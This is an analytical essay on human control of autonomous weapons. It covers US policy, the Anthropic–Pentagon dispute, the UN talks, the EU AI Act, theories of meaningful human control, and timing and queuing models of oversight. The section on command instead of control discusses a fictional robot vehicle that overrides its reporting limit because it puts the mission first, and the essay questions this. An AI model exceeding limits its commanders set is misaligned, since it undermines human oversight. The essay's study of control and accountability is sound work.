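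On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the policy every year afterwards. No new text had been publicly reported by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest available. An unpublished change is possible, because the department could meet its legal duty to inform the defence committees in Congress within 30 days without informing the public.

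The memorandum says little about what the update should contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Someone who cannot approve any actions beforehand could meet this definition by examining the results of one mission and changing the settings for the next. The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, when it accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for it.

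In the same month, a Senate committee moved towards more detailed rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the annual defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define the phrase. Weapons would have to allow operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an engagement. They would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, enough monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of how they selected targets. The bill would also forbid, without qualification, using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

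The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. It would also make the department's independent testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected, although the Pentagon has asked for a two-thirds cut in that office's budget. The full Senate had not yet considered the bill when NOTUS reported on it in the summer.

If Congress passed these rules, the supervision requirement would be hard to apply to a drone built to keep attacking after jamming has cut its link. The designers could include an off switch, but the operator could not use it. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that it was written to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about an update, because the military wants reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write into law that people make decisions about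 the use of force.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit what a military AI system does. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but he did not rule out the weapons for the future.

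In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against Anthropic. It declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about reliability, which tests could help to settle, and partly about who may set limits. The Pentagon can reasonably object that elected leaders and military officers are accountable for the use of force, while a software supplier is not. Depending on a company that might withdraw its product during a war would also be dangerous. In Anthropic's favour, "any lawful use" does little to limit autonomy, because neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve each target. The company that built a model may also know more than its customer about how the model fails.

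The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on, disable it, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year. If agencies carry this out, the limits on military AI will come from the law and the chain of command, and suppliers will have much less power to add their own.

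Some companies are writing general rules for their models. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 ranks human control above completing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct* (2026).

### British and NATO policy

The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) says that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervision in real time or limits that people set beforehand. The ministry argues that constant supervision could be an unnecessary handicap, for example when a ship must open fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react.

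NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for "appropriate" interaction between people and machines. NATO members must also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Like the American directive, the strategy leaves each armed force to decide what is appropriate.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of arms. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules around the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

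*Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records how experts argued in May 2025 over the wording of a requirement for context-appropriate human judgement and control. Britain distinguished judgement, which concerns where, when and how to use a weapon and the legal risks that creates, from control, which is the means of intervening and limiting the weapon's effects. "Context-appropriate" means that the requirement varies with the weapon, the surroundings and the mission. Ireland suggested that a weapon on the open sea, where there are few civilians, might need less direct control than one in a city.

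The phrase has little effect without specific measures. In their 2023 report, the experts had already agreed that states should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train the people who use it. In 2025, France wanted a framework with similar limits and more direct control in some situations, such as the ability to deactivate a weapon when feasible. Australia, Brazil and Germany agreed that direct control is not always necessary. Human Rights Watch replied that people must exercise control at the time of the attack, because they cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage long beforehand.

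The United States opposed the phrase, arguing that the law of war contains no such requirement and that states would interpret the words differently. It wanted the experts to spell out existing law and list measures for complying with it. The objection that the phrase is vague has some merit, but it applies equally to "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's own directive. The United States has instead promoted a voluntary declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

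Russia also rejected the phrase as subjective and without a basis in international law. But it accepted that states can exercise control by limiting a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale, or by intervening and deactivating it. Supporters of the phrase want similar measures. Russia mainly objects to making them an obligation, and insists that each state should choose its own forms of control.

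In a 2022 working paper for the talks, China instead proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. A weapon would be unacceptable only if it were lethal and indiscriminate, operated without human intervention throughout, could not be stopped, and evolved through learning beyond what people expect. The ban would therefore not cover a missile that selected its own targets but could be switched off. Few armies would want a weapon that meets all these criteria, so China could support such a ban without giving up much.

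The states that want a treaty argue that the existing laws of war were not written for machines that make targeting decisions. In the 2025 debate, Austria linked control to the existing duty to call off an attack on a civilian target, which people can fulfil only if they can influence the attack. It added that states are free to create new rules for new technology, as they did for cluster munitions. Britain and Australia took a middle position, regarding human control as a means of complying with the law but not as a separate legal requirement.

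Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding rules to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to limit the rest. It wants people to keep control over a weapon's effects, but doesn't insist on direct control at every moment.

The delegates also disagreed about which weapons the rules should cover. The draft described weapons that can "select and engage" a target without human intervention. Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United States wanted to add "identify", which the United States said would exclude simple mines that explode on contact. Austria replied that the added word would also exclude four of the five loitering munitions the chair had given as examples. These are drones that circle an area until they find something to attack, and they are among the weapons that worry treaty supporters most.

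The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an agreement or were open to one, according to the legal news service Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was enough. Their opposition prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

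The members instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument. Only at the end will they decide, again by consensus, whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. The compromise lets reluctant states help write the text without committing to it. But it makes the text harder to negotiate, because a government may accept strict wording in a voluntary framework that it would refuse in a treaty.

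### European rules for industry

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee AI systems the Act classes as high-risk while those systems are in use. Oversight must be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The law of war requires only feasible precautions, so an attacker with less time has to do less checking. Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead requires stronger oversight for riskier or more autonomous systems, even though these may also be harder to oversee. The Act makes some allowance for this difficulty by requiring manufacturers to build oversight measures into a system only where this is technically feasible. Otherwise, they must identify measures for the organisation that uses the system to carry out.

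Article 14 also lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

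Most of this is compatible with a human on the loop. The Act explicitly requires prior human approval only for remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Much industrial software doesn't count as high-risk under the Act. The high-risk list includes AI that serves as a safety component in water, gas or electricity supply, and AI that assigns work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A program that only chooses the size of a cardboard box would probably be exempt from Article 14's human oversight requirement. It could be covered if it also gave the hardest orders to the packers who had been fastest in the past. The Act is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it doesn't require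 human oversight of software whose mistakes only waste materials.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start for the listed uses in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

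The EU's Machinery Regulation will take effect sooner, on 20 January 2027. It is more concrete than the AI Act because it deals with the physical dangers of particular machines. Autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless vehicle that carries pallets around a warehouse, must either work in an enclosed area with protective barriers or devices, or have sensors that detect people and obstacles nearby. Even if its software learns, the machine must not act beyond its defined task and the space in which it is allowed to move.

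The vehicle also needs a supervisory function for a person at a distance. This function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate picture of where the vehicle is and what it is doing, and warn of dangerous situations that require intervention. The supervisor may order the vehicle only to stop, start, or move to a safe position. The supervisor need not watch all the time, so one person may look after several vehicles, and the regulation does not set a maximum number.

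The vehicle must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. This rule on lost contact is stricter than anything in the American directive, which allows unsupervised autonomous weapons. It is also much easier to follow in a warehouse, where a stopped vehicle only delays pallets.

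## Arguments over when control must be exercised

Laws and official policies mostly leave open whether people must be able to intervene while a system is acting or may exercise all their control before it starts. Philosophers, lawyers and military researchers have proposed anything from having a person choose almost every target to letting a machine work for hours on its initial orders. They disagree partly because they have different ideas of what control is for.

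### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from what makes people responsible for their ordinary actions, and borrow their answer from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. A person controls an action if the process that produced it would have responded to strong reasons for acting differently, and if that process is the person's own. A phobia can stop people from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can make the process somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the process may include machines as well as a brain, so people can control what a machine does without touching it if two conditions hold.

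One condition, tracking, requires the whole system, including its users, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts behind them. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if the facts were different. If a commander wants to spare any building with children inside, the system tracks this reason only if it would detect children who were there, would not report children who weren't, and would change the attack accordingly. A system can have a good record without meeting this condition. For example, one image classifier reliably told wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

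The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and what is morally at stake, and answer for the results. This person need not be able to act at the critical moment. A drunk driver who cannot avoid a crash is still responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink. A pilot who neglected to check the collision-avoidance system before a flight may likewise be responsible for a crash that the system later made unavoidable. Designers must make such checks possible.

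Direct human operation is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition. For example, someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has no meaningful control.

The theory leaves open whose reasons count. They could be an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's, so a car programmed not to exceed the speed limit could be under meaningful human control even while its driver is rushing to hospital. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds an ambiguity in the theory and tries to resolve it so that designers can apply the theory.

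Wood (2026) objects that tracking demands too much. A thermostat follows its owner's setting, but it can't detect that a visiting colleague will fall ill in a cold room. If the owner forgets to change the setting, Wood argues, the owner has been careless but still controls the thermostat. This is a good objection to requiring moral sensitivity of the machine itself, which the law does not require of any weapon. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their test to the machine and its users together, and an owner who can adjust the thermostat at any time can respond to news of the visit.

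Wood also imagines a thermostat that its owner can set only early in the morning, so the owner can't respond to anything that happens later in the day. The main question about weapons that nobody can recall is whether being unable to respond to later events means a loss of control.

### Weapons that nobody can recall

Wood defends autonomous weapons that leave their users out of the loop by comparing them with familiar weapons. Soldiers who lay anti-tank mines or fire long-range artillery can't intervene afterwards, but few people conclude that they have no control over their weapons. They have control because they can roughly foresee what the weapon will do and can limit it. The users of an autonomous weapon can likewise restrict its range, ammunition, running time, area and targets. If they understand the weapon well enough to predict the results, it does what they intend, and Wood considers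 it under meaningful human control.

Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that combines radar with sensors for sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers. Its users could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. They could require all its sensors to indicate a tank before it attacks, or turn off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where a tank causes little vibration.

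The strongest objection is that such limits are only as reliable as the forecast behind them, and forecasts get less reliable with time. Israel's Harpy NG drone can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars to destroy. In that time, an enemy could move a mobile radar from empty land to the grounds of a hospital. Suppose a weapon can't distinguish civilian lorries from military ones, and each hour there is a 5% chance that a civilian lorry enters its search area. The chance of this happening is less than 1% over ten minutes but about 37% over nine hours.

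Wood replies that people never fully control outcomes. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building can't be sure that there are no civilians inside, but still controls the grenade. This definition of control is reasonable, but it makes control less valuable as a safeguard. By Wood's definition, even someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is merely using it negligently. The requirement that users foresee the results is more useful because it could allow a ten-minute search of an empty area and rule out a nine-hour search of a busy one.

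Wood assumes that users act in good faith and that the weapon doesn't learn in the field. If the argument succeeds, autonomous weapons don't necessarily lack human control, but there may still be other reasons not to use them.

Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that weapons are not neutral tools, because the available technology influences what people consider doing and how they justify it. A commander with a weapon that can search a whole grid square may start to plan attacks by grid square. Schwarz adds that people can specify the result they want from a neural network without being able to follow how it gets there. This is a serious problem for target recognition, but much less so for simple limits, such as a weapon running out of fuel after an hour, which people can predict without understanding the network.

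*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, presents a military version of control in advance. It maintains that a human is "always in the loop" because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. The monograph's proposals don't depend on this broad definition of the loop. The people who plan these missions would need special training and certification. Commanders would have to complete a checklist of restrictions for each mission. The military would investigate every unintended attack and could record it in a database like those used for aviation accidents. Such a database would also help show whether commanders' forecasts are usually right.

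### High control by default

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, of the universities of Cagliari and Naples, think that control in advance is rarely enough. They propose a graduated rule, based on five levels of control similar to ICRAC's. By default, a person must choose each target, either alone or from a program's suggestions. Lower levels of control are allowed only for specific weapons and uses on which states have agreed. Each exception depends on the weapon's task, where it operates and how it works, since abilities such as learning or circling for hours make it less predictable. Their suggestions include:

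- Supervision with a veto, for weapons that only defend against objects such as missiles.
- Human approval of targets proposed by a program, for planned attacks on targets that people chose earlier, or for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas.
- No human intervention after launch, but only if the area and period are so limited that each choice of target can still be attributed to a person.

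A salvo of missiles aimed at a particular line of tanks would satisfy the default, even if the missiles coordinate among themselves which tank each will hit, but a Brimstone missile that searches for targets within a box drawn on a map would not. Britain's air force had a similar concern in 2007, when the Brimstone could only choose its own targets. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the air force had the missile modified to let people select targets with a laser.

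The argument for high human control by default is that people have three jobs in the use of weapons. They must catch the machine's failures, be accountable for crimes, and ensure that moral agents make the decisions about human lives. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) also applies these jobs to software that gives advice. Machines make some mistakes that people easily avoid. In tests designed to fool them, image classifiers have taken a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle. A machine that performs better than soldiers on average could still make disastrous errors that a person would have prevented. Since nobody can predict all these errors, high control is the more cautious choice.

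This is a good reason to combine people and machines if together they make fewer errors than the machine alone. But people also make mistakes that machines avoid, and a tired reviewer may reject correct identifications as well as wrong ones. Caution also harms people when it makes a defensive weapon wait too long. The graduated rule makes exceptions for known cases of this kind, but a new type of defence would have to wait until states agreed on it, which could take many years, judging by the UN talks. The proposal would work better with a temporary procedure for urgent defensive uses, though states could abuse that too.

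### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose that armed forces give up control as the ideal. Their model is mission command, a practice with Prussian origins in which commanders state the purpose of an operation, the result they want and the risks they accept, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. They argue that armies should treat machines the same way, because an enemy can jam the link to a robot and constant supervision wastes the robot's speed. People would set the intent and limits, machines would carry out the mission, and commanders would remain accountable, as they are for human subordinates.

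They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report back with a recommendation if leaving the route would lengthen the journey by more than 5%. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches surgery.

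Hepworth and colleagues see the detour as the kind of initiative that commanders expect of a good subordinate. But the vehicle exceeded its limit because its software gave the mission's purpose priority over it. That seems sensible for a 7% detour with a dying soldier on board, but it would be alarming if the limit were the edge of the area in which a weapon may attack. A commander's order would therefore have to specify which limits are absolute, which may give way, and what the machine should do if it loses contact. Under the EU's rule that driverless machinery must stop without its supervisory function, the vehicle would have stopped and left the soldier in the woods.

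The most doubtful premise is that machines can understand a commander's intent well enough to act on it in unexpected situations. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's side of shared understanding. They also accept that mutual trust is impossible, because the machine can't trust anyone. Still, they rely on a story in which the machine interprets its orders correctly, which can't show that real machines would. They use it to revise an earlier assessment of whether machines can follow the principles of mission command, changing "yes and no" to "yes" for four of them, including intent and initiative.

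Command and control also differ less than they first appear to. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require neither. A machine that reliably followed a well-informed commander's intent could satisfy both their tracking and tracing conditions.

### When approval is only a formality

A rule that a person must approve each action can also fail. Amoroso and colleagues argue that decision-support systems, which recommend actions to a person who formally decides, can leave only a "procedural façade of control", where the person can reject the advice but lacks the time or information to tell whether it is wrong. The graduated rule also has this problem, since its default lets a person choose from a program's suggestions.

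Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the lack of time. One is that the time pressure is imposed, as in a nuclear attack. A missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and leaders must use part of that time to establish whether the warning is genuine. Supporters of AI hope that faster analysis of sensor data will leave more time for the decision. But even a very accurate system may occasionally report an attack that isn't happening, and the consequences could be so terrible that people would have to check its warnings. If, for illustration, AI shortened the analysis by six minutes but its output needed seven extra minutes of checking, leaders would have one minute less to decide. Amoroso and colleagues show that such a loss is possible, not that it is likely.

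Superiors can also choose to impose time pressure. One example comes from press reports that Israeli officers reviewing AI-generated targets in Gaza felt judged by how many targets they produced. In such cases, the software creates more work, but superiors decide how quickly people must get through it and could instead employ more reviewers or accept fewer targets.

One way to tell imposed from chosen time pressure is to ask what would be lost if the person took twice as long to decide. The *Gravely*'s crew could have lost the ship, while delaying an attack on a weapons depot that will still be there next week might lose nothing. Many cases lie in between, such as a strike on a moving commander who may soon disappear from view. Whether pressure counts as imposed or chosen can also depend on the period considered. An air-defence crew may have only seconds to respond to an attack because its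 government decided years earlier not to buy longer-range defences.

Even with enough time, reviewers may have reasons to agree with the machine. An officer who wrongly rejects its advice may be personally blamed, while one who follows bad advice can blame the software. A proposed target is also easy to see, but reasons to doubt it may take effort to find. Amoroso and colleagues recommend training people to be sceptical, clearly dividing responsibilities, and designing interfaces that slow high-stakes decisions. Slowing decisions makes sense when the time pressure is chosen, but may defeat the purpose of the system when the pressure is imposed.

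Wood largely shares their worry about decision-support systems but draws a different conclusion. Wood calls a machine "will-extending" if it carries out what a person has decided, and "will-offloading" if the person defers to its recommendation. An officer who carefully plans an autonomous attack may therefore have more control than one who approves a list of targets without thinking. This comparison of a good planner with a bad reviewer is fair, but planners can be careless too. They may even take the search area and target settings from another program's recommendation.

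### Blame without control

When something goes wrong, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who had little real control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to take over. One of them raised the nose until the plane stalled. When the nose was far too high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze. American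 news reports focused on the pilots' errors, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

Elish sees the same pattern in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, in which operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. This made the accident worse, but the operators needed to know the water level and the control room had no direct display of it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving.

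Operators don't always get the blame when an automated system fails. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians couldn't see that the machine was malfunctioning, and the public learned what had happened only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator could see that something was wrong. A few well-known cases can't establish how common moral crumple zones are, and Elish deals with public blame rather than legal liability.

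Moral crumple zones make it risky to rely on tracing alone. An army could easily ensure that every attack leads back to a named officer, without giving that officer the time or knowledge to prevent a mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rule this out by requiring real understanding. The commander in the story of the robot vehicle is in a more awkward position, because if the soldier had died during the detour, investigators would have found the commander's approval on record, even though it came after the vehicle had set off. It would be fairer to ask whether a competent person with the same information and time could have acted differently. If not, responsibility would lie more with those who designed the system, set its limits or decided how fast people had to work.

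### What evidence could settle

Some people believe it is wrong for a machine to decide whether a person lives or dies, however accurate it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention the Holy See as one supporter. Evidence about error rates could not refute this belief, but its supporters would still have to explain when a missile that follows its programming starts to decide. Other questions of value are whose reasons a system should follow, how much extra risk soldiers should accept to protect civilians, and whether knowingly taking a risk is enough to make someone responsible for the result.

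Other disagreements depend on facts that researchers could measure. To find out whether approval is more than a formality, they could hide known errors in a list of proposed targets, give officers ten seconds, one minute or ten minutes for each target, and count how many errors they catch and how many correct targets they reject. For nuclear warnings, researchers could run exercises to compare how much time leaders have left with and without AI, taking into account the time spent checking its output. To test control in advance, they could record how often conditions change between launch and attack, and whether commanders' limits would have prevented the resulting mistakes. To test meaningful human command, they could put machines in situations their orders did not cover and ask commanders who don't know the outcome to judge whether the machines did what the commanders would have wanted.

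Whether to forbid autonomous weapons until states approve them or allow them until they prove harmful depends on both facts and values. Tests can estimate how often a weapon would kill civilians by mistake and how many lives it would save. They can't determine how much uncertainty is acceptable before its first use, or whether a government may put its own soldiers' lives ahead of those of foreign civilians.

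## Calculating how much a person can control

Four simple mathematical models estimate whether a person has time to decide, how many machines one person can supervise, how many people it takes to handle a stream of decisions, and whether checking a decision improves the result. The numbers in the examples are illustrative unless the text names a source.

### Time to decide

A ship's radar normally can't detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. The distance at which this happens, in kilometres, is about

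4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height),

with both heights in metres. This is a metric version of a formula in the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (1997). An antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres give about 28 km. At 850 metres a second, roughly two and a half times the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in about 32 seconds.

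The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar needs 6 seconds to establish a reliable track, the ship's defensive missile averages 1,000 metres a second, and it must hit the attacker at least 2 km away to keep debris off the ship. The attacker reaches that point 30 seconds after crossing the horizon. Tracking takes 6 of those seconds and the defensive missile's flight takes 2, which leaves 22 seconds for the decision.

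Allowing for a miss makes the budget much tighter, because the first interception must then happen farther out. The table assumes that the crew needs 2 seconds to see whether a shot has missed, that one decision covers all the shots, and that each shot has an 80% chance of hitting.

| Successive shots | Time left to decide | Chance of stopping the missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 seconds | 80% |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 96% |
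| 3 | 1 second | 99.2% |

Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, give 15 seconds as a typical time for a manual decision. They worked at the laboratory that helped develop the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which links a ship's radars and weapons. In this example, an officer who takes 15 seconds has time for only one shot, narrowly missing the unrounded limit of 14.8 seconds for a second. A system that fires immediately has time for three. Waiting for approval would raise the chance of the incoming missile getting through from 0.8% to 20%. Firing two defensive missiles together would reduce that to 4%, if whatever makes one miss doesn't also affect the other.

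Prengaman and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a slightly faster missile appears at about 18.5 km and arrives 20 seconds later. A 15-second decision would leave 5 seconds for everything else, and they conclude that manual decisions are impossible in this case.

Replacing approval with a veto may save little time. If the officer needs 15 seconds to recognise that a target is an airliner, the veto window must also last 15 seconds, so the ship fires no earlier than it would with approval. A five-second window leaves time for the second shot but closes before the officer understands the situation. Approval can be faster when an attack is obvious, because an officer who recognises it after 8 seconds can approve firing immediately, while a veto system waits for its window to end unless the officer can tell it to fire early.

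Human decisions are much easier when missiles are slower or warning comes earlier. At 90% of the speed of sound, the missile in the example would take 90 seconds to arrive. Raising the antenna to 40 metres would add 9 seconds against the faster missile. By the same formula, a radar aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect that missile about 235 km away, more than four and a half minutes before it arrived. In *Missile Defense Problem*, Boord and Hoffman describe a missile travelling at the speed of sound that radar detects 56 km away. It comes only 3.4 km closer during a ten-second reaction. But the formula gives only the greatest possible detection range, and radar may take longer to detect a small missile against a cluttered coastline.

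The time available for human review can also shrink without any change in the physics. The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker showing that the average time attackers take to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure fell to a year around 2021 and to less than a day in 2026. A four-hour human review of each repair would take up a negligible part of a year, but more than a sixth of the 2026 average.

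When people have too little time to make each decision, they can still set rules beforehand. Ousborne's *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* argued in 1993 that crews should manage a ship's defensive weapons through preset rules because they could not react to each threat in real time. In the Ship Self-Defense System, for example, officers assign rules to sectors around the ship, such as a minimum target speed of 500 knots, and choose whether each weapon fires automatically.

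The designers also set a tolerable rate of false actions for each step. The system is allowed to give its operators one false alert every 24 hours. The permitted rates for firing are classified, but normal automatic missile launches must be ten times rarer than automatic gunfire. In a dangerous situation, officers can select a more sensitive setting, which lets the system fire on weaker evidence.

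This gives people a measurable form of control in advance. But the rates concern false tracks, such as radar echoes from the sea, and don't account for real friendly or civilian aircraft being mistaken for hostile ones. That mistake has caused several air-defence accidents, and preventing it also requires reliable identification.

### Machines per operator

For supervising several machines, the basic formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to put it back on course. Fan-out, the number of machines that one person can supervise without any of them standing neglected, is

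neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, fan-out is 5. While the operator deals with one robot, the other four are working.

The formula assumes that the robots need help one at a time and that the operator notices immediately. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) therefore adds waiting time to interaction time, since a machine may have to wait while the operator is busy with another one or hasn't realised that it needs help. With 15 seconds of waiting, fan-out in the example falls from 5 to 3, because 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3.

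To estimate real waiting times, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on missions against air defences. Including these waits lowered the calculated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operators. The reduction was 36% even in the most automated version, where the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed attention accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones.

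One version of the software predicted when several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Everyone supervised four drones, so the experiment measured delays but did not test the predicted limits.

Waiting times rise sharply as an operator approaches full load, the point at which requests take up all of the operator's time. Someone who is busy half the time can clear a backlog in the gaps between requests. At 90% the gaps are so small that new requests often arrive before the old backlog has gone. In a standard model, where requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is

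average handling time × load ÷ (1 − load).

For requests that take 15 seconds on average, this gives:

| Operator's load | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 seconds |
| 80% | 60 seconds |
| 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 95% | 4 minutes 45 seconds |

Waits would be shorter if requests came at more regular intervals. A machine that is already waiting usually doesn't send further requests, so with a small group of machines the queue can't grow without limit, but more and more of them stand idle or drift off course.

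In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler (2025) applied this model to a remote pilot who radios air traffic control on behalf of several air taxis. They took call lengths from an earlier simulator study with 12 licensed pilots, then ran 1,000 simulations for each number of aircraft. Tripling the number of aircraft from 4 to 12 raised the pilot's load from 28% to 80% and the average wait per call more than ninefold, from 6 seconds to 56.

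Earlier research on supervising several aircraft suggests that people perform worse when they are busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. In this simulation, 6 to 10 aircraft would keep the pilot within that range. But Saephan and Sadler question whether the range applies to this kind of work. They also assume that pilots switch between aircraft instantly, which matters a great deal near the limit. If switching added five seconds to each call, the load with 10 aircraft would rise from 68% to about 92%, and the average wait from 30 seconds to more than three minutes.

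The first example has the same problem. Each robot takes up 15 of every 75 seconds, or 20% of the operator's time, so a fan-out of 5 leaves no spare time. Limiting the robots to 70% of the operator's time would allow only three.

Operators can share machines by answering requests from a common queue, which Morgansen (2012) calculated could raise the number of vehicles per operator by up to 50%. If two operators are each 80% busy with 15-second requests, pooling the requests cuts the average wait from 60 seconds to about 27, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. But both operators must be familiar with all the machines, so each request may take longer.

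### Decisions per day

If decisions are numerous but not urgent, the main question is how many reviewers an organisation needs. Checking 1,000 decisions a day for 10 minutes each takes about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts without breaks. If reviewers spend only 70% of their time on the checks, the number of shifts rises to 30, and requiring two people to check each decision doubles that to 60.

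The Ukrainian platform Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Checking each one for 10 minutes would take 2,000 hours a week. Fifty people could do this by working 40 hours each without breaks, and an army could assign that many.

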